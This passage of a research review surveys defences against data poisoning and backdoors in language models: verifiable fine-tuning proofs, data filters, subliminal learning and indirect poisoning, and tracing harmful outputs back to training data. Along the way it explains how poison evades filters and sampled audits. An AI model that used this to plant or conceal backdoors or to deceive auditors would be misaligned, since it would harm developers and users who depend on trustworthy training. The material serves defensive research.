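*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a working system for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. The system can choose batches from a public random seed, so an auditor can recompute the choice, or it can keep the choice secret and prove only that each example belongs to the dataset.

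The equations work with whole numbers, so the system multiplies each number in the model by 2¹⁴ and rounds the result, which turns 0.1 into 1,638. It also approximates some functions. The proof therefore accepts any updated weight within a set tolerance. Models fine-tuned this way were slightly worse, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

On a server with several GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a small set of added weights and 31.2 seconds for a set twice as large. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. One pass through the main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps. Proving them one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 15 hours.

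These times are hard to interpret because the paper never names the model or gives its size. Every example still has to pass through the original weights, so proofs should take longer for a larger model. The paper also reports results for passes of 10,000 steps, although none of the datasets it describes is large enough to need that many.

When Akgül and colleagues tampered with the learning rate and another training setting, the proofs failed, as they should. The researchers did not try to plant a backdoor. They argue that the limits on each step prevent anyone from exploiting the tolerance, but an attack that spreads small changes over thousands of steps would be a much harder test.

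Neither the proof nor a replay rules out a backdoor in the published base model. In one version, a secure enclave (an isolated part of the processor) also certifies the software that chooses the batches, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. The proof still covers the arithmetic, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the enclave for that.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA training on a 13-billion-parameter model. An earlier system, zkDL, covers full training, but only for image networks with tens of millions of parameters.

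### A proposal for frontier training

Proving every step of a frontier run in this way is out of the question for now. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own design reduces the cost by proving only random samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
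2. At every step, the GPUs fingerprint six sets of intermediate results in each layer. A device that the auditor installs or can verify also fingerprints the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to publish records of a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of its results at random.
4. The developer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the calculation, and proves that the chosen results are correct and match the fingerprints.

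The design also checks the GPUs' real floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, whereas earlier systems checked a whole-number approximation. It therefore needs deterministic training. The table gives the estimated resources needed for different checks on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and an example plan for a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost | Checks in the example plan |
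|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A complete step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The plan costs about $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. Deterministic arithmetic and fingerprinting would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training itself.

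Most of these figures are calculations, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from deterministic training, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. They did not build the proof system. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in real floating-point arithmetic. The backward pass is the part of a training step that works out how to change the weights. Their first goal is a model with only one million parameters, and they warn that a fundamental obstacle at that size would force them to redesign the protocol. They still estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

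The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, so even a successful first version would cover only part of current practice.

Sampling makes the system practical, but, like partial replay, it can miss a falsified step. If the developer falsifies one step out of 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one check in the example plan falls on that step, and most checks examine a single operation. The auditor usually tests 4,605 random entries of an operation's result. This is almost certain to reveal a change to 1% of the entries, but would miss a change to 0.01% of them more than half the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the other fingerprints to help detect such small changes, but acknowledge they haven't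 proved it.

The design is much better at detecting large amounts of undeclared data than small amounts. If a developer secretly trained on 10% more text than it declared, an auditor who checked 49 random inputs would have a 99% chance of noticing. An auditor would need several million checks to have the same chance of detecting 250 poisoned documents added to a dataset the size of OPEN-1B's.

GPUs also make occasional errors that nobody notices, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain 100 to 1,000 of them. An honest developer would therefore fail some exact checks, and a dishonest one could blame a deliberate change on a hardware fault. The same problem affects any audit that requires a bit-for-bit match, including a complete replay.

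### Proving something about the content

Signatures, certificates and training proofs don't check what the dataset contains, so none of them rules out poison in the data a developer declares. But both of the recent proof designs also let a developer prove limited claims about the data's content without revealing it.

Akgül and colleagues attach tags to each example and prove that training stayed within a quota for each category, such as 600 medical examples per pass. This helps enforce a policy on sensitive data. It does little against poisoning, because the tags come from whoever prepared the data, and an attacker can make a poisoned example look like an ordinary one.

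Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the secret data, inside the proof, to show that the share of documents it flags stays below a limit. The auditor would know which test the developer had run without seeing any of the text. But in a dataset with 332 million documents, like OPEN-1B's, a random sample of a million would have only about a 53% chance of containing any of 250 poisoned documents. The developer could in principle test every document and prove it had done so, but the result would still depend on how well the classifier recognises the poison.

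## Searching the training data for poison

A data audit searches the recorded training data for poison. It flags examples using a signal, a property that differs between poisoned and clean examples, such as strange wording or an unusual effect on a model. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Flagging more examples tends to raise both rates, so a high detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

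### Rules and deduplication

The simplest filters apply fixed rules to one document at a time. They may remove pages with too many symbols, pages with banned phrases, or text that a small language model rates as very improbable. Developers mostly use such rules to improve quality, but a rule against improbable text should also catch the gibberish backdoor, because random tokens made up most of each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, so an attacker might need to publish more than 250 documents for the required 250 to reach the training run. Poison for their German backdoor would be harder to catch with such rules because fluent German is not suspicious in itself.

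Deduplication compares documents with each other. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, so software can find them quickly. To find near-copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and calculates

similarity = (runs that both documents contain) / (runs that at least one of them contains)

If the similarity score for two documents is above a limit such as 0.8, deduplication keeps only one of them. This stops an attacker who posts the same text on hundreds of sites, but it does little against documents that share only a trigger. Each gibberish document began with a different snippet and ended with new random tokens, so any two had very few runs of words in common. An auditor could search for short strings that recur in unrelated documents, but the search would also find cookie notices, software licences and page footers. Few published studies have tested deduplication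 as a poison filter, and there is no reliable estimate of its detection rate.

### Outliers inside a trained model

In 2018, researchers proposed two ways to find poison by examining a model trained on the suspect data. When a network processes an image, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer uses to choose a label. A backdoored classifier can respond to a trigger only if the trigger changes the representation, so images with the trigger should have different representations from clean images with the same label.

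One method, spectral signatures, takes all the images with one label and finds the direction v in which their representations vary most. If hᵢ is the representation of image i and μ is the average for the label, the image's score is

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The auditor deletes the images with the highest scores. The other method, activation clustering, splits the representations for each label into two groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect. SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures, estimates the normal spread of a class in a way that the poison distorts less.

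All three methods require the developer to train a model on the suspect data first, and they fail if the poisoned examples don't form a distinct group. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker can prevent such a group from forming.

A newer filter for the fine-tuning data of language models uses a different signal, the gradient, or the correction that a single example would make to the model's weights. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that a few directions usually dominate the gradient of a clean example, while a poisoned example's gradient is spread more evenly across directions. The filter scores each example by this evenness, without having to group the examples. An attacker who knew how the scoring works could try to write poisoned examples whose gradients look clean.

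### A controlled test on mislabelled images

Dey and Islam studied FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels of training images, as a dishonest crowd worker could. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. FLIP mislabels 1,500 of them, choosing the labels so that training on the mislabelled set has nearly the same effect as training on openly poisoned images. The resulting classifier labelled 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture, although no training image contained the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

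One of the audits they tested compares each image with the k images most similar to it:

d(i) = (neighbours with a different label from image i) / k

A high score suggests that an image's label is wrong. The researchers kept the labels and scoring formula fixed and changed only the model whose representations were used to measure similarity between images. They measured the probability that a random mislabelled image scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a version of the attack that turns dogs into cats, this probability was 0.546 with representations from the poisoned classifier and 0.967 with those from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels. To test whether the poison caused the low result, the researchers trained the same classifier on correct labels, and the probability rose to 0.995. Training on wrong labels had taught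 the poisoned classifier to group mislabelled images with the class given by their labels.

The older methods also deleted far more clean data. The table shows how many clean images each audit had to delete to catch 90% of the mislabelled ones, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. The last audit compares each image's DINOv2 representation with the average for every class and flags images that fit another class better than their own.

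| Audit | Attack on trucks | Attack on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 (23%) | Caught only 76% after deleting half of the data |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 (18%) | 23,617 (49%) |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 (18%) | Caught only 85% after deleting half of the data |
| The classifier's own training error | 14,382 (30%) | 29,393 (61%) |
| Class averages, with DINOv2 | 69 (0.1%) | 2,082 (4%) |

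Activation clustering did much worse with an independent model, DINOv2, because the method ignores labels and looks for the effect of the trigger, which only the poisoned classifier had learned.

Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier on the data that each audit kept, which tests protection better than a detection score does. After the class-average audit deleted 2,981 images, the truck attack worked only 0.2% of the time. The dog attack still worked 24.3% of the time, down from 94.7%. For comparison, a classifier trained on correct labels confuses dogs with cats about 6% of the time. On the same dog data, a published method for finding label errors scored slightly higher on detection (0.959 compared with 0.951), but the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after retraining. This can happen because the detection score covers the ranking of all 50,000 images, while an audit deletes only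 those at the top.

When the researchers let the attacker choose labels to evade the class-average audit, the audit found 1.4% of the mislabelled dogs. The simpler neighbour audit, which this attacker was not trying to evade, found 58.5% of the same wrong labels. Once the attacker had adapted, catching 45% of the wrong labels instead of 28% lowered the attack's success by about two percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in three runs.

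The study covers one dataset, one type of network and one working trigger. DINOv2 was trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10, so it may be less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures. The approach also doesn't apply directly to pretraining on text, which has no labels to check. But auditors of language models could retrain on the filtered data to see whether the filter worked.

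### Language models that read the data

A language model can judge what an example means. The auditor gives it each example with instructions, asks for a rating, and removes examples that score badly. This should work well when the bad behaviour is visible in the examples. For instance, Souly and colleagues used examples with harmful answers to make a fine-tuned model obey harmful requests after a trigger. A competent judge should flag those answers even if it misses the trigger.

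Less obvious poison is another matter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors, which learn the patterns of normal text and flag anything unusual. The poison was designed to make a fine-tuned model leak proprietary training data, but each example looked like an ordinary question and answer on a relevant subject. Most of the setups caught none of it. The best, an anomaly detector applied to the answers alone, still missed more than half. Its F1 score was 0.378, where

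F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the detection rate, and P is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. A perfect filter scores 1.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that data filters which stopped ordinary poison did not reliably stop the poison they had designed. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared filters on 19 poisoned datasets that combine images and text. Three existing filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison on average, and their results varied greatly between attacks. The paper's new filter caught at least 90% in every dataset, but its own developers ran the test. The researchers in both studies had some interest in showing that existing filters fail, because they had designed either the attack or a competing filter. The low figures are therefore stronger evidence that these filters can fail than of how often they do.

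Having a judge model read all the training data also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it, so a judge as large as the model in training would add about a third to the computation for the run. Developers can use a much smaller judge, or reserve a large one for fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than the pretraining set.

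Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret, because an attacker who has a copy can rewrite poison until it passes. This conflicts with publishing a complete training record, which has to include the filtering code. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by showing the code to an auditor in confidence, but a fully open project can't. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples in the data from time to time. If the filter stops catching them, an insider may have weakened or replaced it.

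### The arithmetic of scale

Even an excellent filter lets some poison through, and an attacker can compensate by publishing more. If 250 documents have to reach the training run and the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs

250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000 documents

Banerjee and Aarne work through this for an imaginary model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that poisoned documents average 1,150 tokens. The first two rows of the table are based on their figures, and the third extends the calculation to a filter ten times better.

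| Detection rate | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues report that their own poisoned documents were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250,000 documents would contain 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the data.

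The calculation also makes other assumptions, most importantly that 250 documents would still be enough in an imaginary dataset nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiments. The attacker also has to place 250,000 documents where the developer will collect them. This may be possible, since the Pravda network has published far more, but researchers noticed that campaign. On average, 250 of the documents would get through, so the attacker would fall short almost half the time. They would need to place about 277,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least 250 through.

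The calculation also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently, which is unrealistic. An attacker who finds one wording that passes the filter can produce thousands of variations on it, while an auditor can use one poisoned document to find others like it or from the same source, and remove many that the filter missed.

False alarms are a separate problem. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag one million of one billion clean documents. If the data also contained 250 poisoned documents and the filter flagged them all, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. At one minute per document, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to check them.

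A developer could delete all the flagged documents without looking at them. Losing 0.1% of the data would hardly matter if the false alarms were random, but they seldom are. A filter that looks for malicious code, for example, might remove much of the material from which a model learns about computer security. The developer would lose 180 million documents at the 18% false-alarm rate that activation clustering had in the truck test. Banerjee and Aarne observe that many filters with good detection rates in small experiments become impractical for this reason.

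### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Some poison has no visible form, so even a patient expert would find nothing wrong with it. The best-known example comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model can pick up a preference from another model's output on an unrelated subject. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

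1. They instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
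5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training. After it was trained on lists of numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, that share rose to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt and as much as 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. An auditor could not have found the preference for wolves by reading all 10,000 lists, because they contained only numbers.

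Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point, and a simplified version of their argument shows why the subject of the data may not matter. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's preference corresponds to a small change δ in them. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

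Δ = ηJᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to pull the student's weights toward the teacher's. The argument doesn't establish how far they move or whether the preference becomes noticeable. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and even the direction isn't guaranteed.

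A backdoor can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names. The rate was 20.2% for names that the teacher had not seen in training.

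The student in this experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A second version used only the teacher's text, but with 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. An outsider would therefore find it difficult to poison a developer's data in this way. The danger is greater for developers who regularly train new models on the output of older ones, because an unnoticed backdoor in an older model could pass to its successor.

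### Whether teacher and student must share a starting model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary because, without them, the student lacks the internal structures that link a particular pattern of numbers to a preference.

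Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition isn't absolute. They used small models for which the starting weights, training data and data order were known, so they could vary each separately. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control student was, and the median increase among those students in percentage points.

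| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Without shared weights, the effect was usually too weak to matter. But the largest increase in the fourth row was 61 points, so a developer can't rule out a strong effect just because the models have different origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why the effect is usually weak. It treats a preference as a fixed change added to the model's internal calculations, and part of that change is specific to each model. The unrelated data mostly reflects the specific part, which has little effect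 on a different model. Lists of numbers may also be unusually poor at transmitting traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions work in which ordinary text passed a trait between different architectures.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with LoRA but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from fine-tuning did so in only 12.9% without it. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after fine-tuning all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

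The disagreement matters because shuffling or paraphrasing suspect data could be a simple way for developers to clean it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points to earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% did in OLMo models. Shuffling a list doesn't change how often each number appears, so it may not be enough to remove the effect.

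Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning in a dataset. Some partial methods now exist. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's hidden trait from its data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. It also describes research that traced most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring those tokens during training largely removed the effect, but finding them requires a good idea of which model wrote the data and which traits to compare.

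For now, an auditor may learn more from the source of synthetic data than from its content. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to be especially careful with data generated by the model they are training, because the transfer is strongest when models share a starting point. If the training record accurately listed the source of each sample, an auditor could find such data without recognising the poison.

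### A target text that never appears

A model can also learn a specific response that appears nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues call this indirect data poisoning in *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026). They developed it so that the owner of a dataset could prove that somebody else had trained on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and keeps them out of the dataset. The owner then uses a computer search to find other texts that change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would, and adds those texts to the dataset. FLIP's misleading labels imitate the effect of openly poisoned images in a similar way.

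Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. In one test, they gave a 360-million-parameter model four secret prompts, each with a one-token response, and poisoned 0.003% of the training tokens. They checked whether the right token for each prompt was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. An unpoisoned model would pass for any one prompt about once in 2,500 tries, and for all four about three times in 100 trillion. The researchers reported results with about that probability of occurring by chance. For the largest model, with longer responses and less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, the probability was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison didn't noticeably lower the models' scores on standard tests.

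An auditor who searched this training data for the secret response would not find it. Souly and colleagues conclude from the work that filtering data may not be enough to rule out backdoors. But the poisoned texts might be conspicuous. They were selected only for their effect on the weights, not for readability, so a simple rule against improbable text might remove them. The researchers also added each text more than once, and deduplication would delete the extra copies.

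The result also falls short of a practical attack. Getting a particular token into a model's 20 most likely continuations is enough to prove ownership of a dataset, but it is a much weaker effect than making the model write insecure code when triggered. Whoever makes the poison also has to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, but not its starting weights, since the poison worked on models that began training from different ones.

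Banerjee and Aarne also describe inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. A search for known triggers or known bad behaviour would miss these too. The model learns the rule from many examples together, so an auditor who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

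## Tracing bad behaviour back to the data that caused it

Once a model has produced a harmful output, investigators have a clue they lacked in the earlier search for poison, and they can work backwards from it through the training record. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, proposed this as a complement to defences that try to prevent poisoning, because stronger attacks routinely break new defences soon after release. Their tool sorts the training data into clusters, discards those that don't seem to have contributed to the bad output, and repeats this until only suspicious examples remain.

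Tracing bad behaviour back to the training data is only possible if the developer has kept that data and lets the investigator use it, so outsiders cannot do it for DeepSeek R1.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the output's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. The largest of these was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to scan for every answer. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A passage's closest matches are next to where the passage itself would appear in the list, so one lookup finds the longest match starting at a given word. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing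 took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace is most useful when a model repeats text from its training data, such as a malicious web address. It would help little with the gibberish backdoor, because a string of random tokens has no long match anywhere. Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source first was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many unrelated files also contain.

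Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a training document caused an output just because it contains exactly the same words, since the model may have learned them elsewhere.

### Searching for the same behaviour

CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, looks for similar behaviour instead of similar wording. It is for models that suggest a programmer's next lines of code, and it traces an unsafe suggestion to the fine-tuning files that taught it. The investigator needs the fine-tuning data and a report containing the prompt and the bad suggestion, but not the model's weights. The search has three steps:

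1. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, reads the report and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including ways an attacker might disguise it.
2. A search program splits every training file into functions, compares each function with the unsafe code, and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. The language model reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

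Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but each standard search covered only 80,000 clean files from these, plus 20 planted ones (140 for one type of attack). The planted files trained the model to do one of three unsafe things: build web pages from unchecked input, which can let an attacker run code; switch off the check that confirms a website's identity; or open a service to every network the computer is connected to.

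Across eight attacks, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 for 500 files. The attacks worked on 17% to 89% of the test prompts before the researchers removed the flagged files, and on at most 3% afterwards. Presumably the researchers fine-tuned the model again without those files, but they don't describe this step in detail. The miss rate stayed at 2% or less in a test with 8 million clean files, and rose to only 5% when the attacker padded the planted functions with irrelevant code.

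On the same attacks, the 2022 clustering method missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. Gao and colleagues explain that planted code is written to look harmless, so it doesn't form a separate cluster. Yet Shan and colleagues had reported that their clustering method withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it. Success against one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a method, including CodeTracer, will work against others.

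### False alarms in ordinary code

CodeTracer's false-alarm rate rounds to zero, but it flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per case. In cases where the attacker planted 20 files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were planted ones. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three unsafe habits are common in ordinary code, so the measured rate means little unless the clean test files include enough code of this kind.

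How much this matters depends on the investigator's goal. Someone cleaning the dataset can delete a few dozen extra files from 80,000 with little effect, and a file in which a careless programmer switched off a security check is poor training material anyway. But Gao and colleagues also present CodeTracer as a way to identify who planted the backdoor, and most of the flagged files would point to innocent people. CodeTracer can establish that a file contains the same unsafe behaviour as the bad suggestion, but not that the file caused the suggestion. To separate planted files from careless ones, the investigator could look for an unusual phrase that several flagged files share, which might be the trigger, or check the training record for a common contributor.

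Gao and colleagues also assume that users report bad suggestions honestly. They recommend that a human check reports first, because someone could invent one to have another person's code removed.

### Estimating each example's influence

OLMoTrace and CodeTracer both depend on a visible resemblance between the poison and the output, which some poison lacks. Influence functions instead estimate how the model would have behaved if one example had been missing from its training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training example z on an output z′ as

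I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

Here θ\* is the trained weights, and ∇L(θ\*, z) and ∇L(θ\*, z′) are the gradients of the loss for the training example z and the output z′. Each gradient gives the direction of weight change that would raise that loss fastest. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient for z by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how the weights would have shifted without z. A high positive score means that leaving out z would probably have made the output less likely, so z is a possible cause of it.

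The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers use approximations, but they still have to compute a gradient for every example they want to score.

The formula is also valid only if training ended at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and developers usually stop training large models before reaching one. Its scores estimate the effect of removing a single example. A backdoor planted by 250 documents would probably survive the removal of any one of them, so even a perfectly accurate score could be close to zero for each document, although together they are the whole cause.

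Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well influence scores identify the training data responsible for a behaviour. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For each behaviour that disappeared, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for those with words like "himself", which a keyword search found every time. For facts it was at most 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France in a test about capitals. An investigator using these scores would therefore have to rule out many false leads.

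*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also found relatively poor results on a range of tasks. *MAGIC* (2025) is more encouraging. Its method predicted almost exactly how removing a random 1% of the training data would change a model's output, though it was less accurate when 20% was removed. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it is hard to scale to many outputs, which may matter less to an investigator with only one output to explain.

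### A harmful habit that nobody planted

Researchers can also estimate influence from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to explain a real fault in Ai2's 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which worked like a trigger that nobody had chosen.

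The fault appeared after training on 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's activations differed between a harmful answer and a refusal, then looked for training pairs whose two answers differed in a similar way. The pairs they flagged included some in which the "better" answer complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one refused. An automated grading process had produced these labels.

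When the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model, it gave 63% fewer harmful answers. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge, both of which gave worse results. Some harmful answers remained in every case, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or other data contributed to the fault.

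### Retraining without the suspects

Retraining without the suspected data is the most direct test of whether it caused the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, this is strong evidence that the data was necessary. If the behaviour persists, the removed data may still be poisoned, because enough other poisoned data may remain to cause it. For example, removing 300 of 600 poisoned documents would leave 300, more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

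Comparing models trained with and without an example is harder if training isn't reproducible. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, in a small network, the effect of removing one example became visible only after averaging over very many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 removals that took 2,550 training runs of a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all 1,024 text sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights, data order and division into batches.

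If the record is complete and training is bitwise reproducible, a rerun with some documents removed is identical to the original run until it reaches the first removed document. Rounding differences between chips can't explain any difference after that point. But deleting a document can also change which documents are batched together. Suppose each batch contains four documents and the investigator deletes the third. If the software closes the gap, the first batch becomes documents 1, 2, 4 and 5, the next starts with document 6, and every later batch changes too. The result then reflects the new batches as well as the missing document.

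*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) avoids this by replacing each deleted example with a dummy text that has no effect on the weights, so the remaining examples keep their original batches, seeds and learning rates. The training code also has to sum the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because averaging over fewer examples would give each remaining example more influence.

Abdullah X tested this by continuing to train existing models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on a single GPU. One run skipped the unwanted examples, and another used a copy of the dataset from which they had been erased. Both runs produced identical weights. In tests on a smaller model, deleting the examples without keeping their places always produced different weights. The method requires a detailed record and a checkpoint from before the first deleted example, so a developer has to plan for it.

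Keeping the original seed is the right choice for explaining why a particular model misbehaves, but it is not enough to show that the same data would affect other models in the same way. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that the results of removing data can depend on the training seed, and recommended averaging over several seeds.

Reinforcement learning complicates this further because, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out, changing one example can change the data that the model later generates and learns from. An investigator who reruns training on the recorded answers would miss this effect, but if the model writes new answers, the two runs no longer differ by only that one example.

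### What a retraining test costs

An investigator can save time by restarting from the last checkpoint before the first suspected document. With one document at a random position, this saves about half the run on average. But Abdullah X calculates that, with m documents scattered at random, the share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

For 250 documents, that is 99.6%. A test on the largest Olmo 3 model could therefore take almost as long as the original 56-day run, and each new list of suspected documents would need another test. Tests on fine-tuning data take much less time because that stage is shorter.

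An option for pretraining data that takes less compute might be to add the suspected documents to a small model's training data and see whether the backdoor appears. This could work because, in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. If the backdoor does appear, that would show that the documents can plant it, but not that they did so in the larger model.

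### Behaviour that nobody has noticed

Text search, influence estimates and retraining all start from a bad output, so an investigator can't use them to trace a backdoor until someone other than the attacker comes across its trigger.

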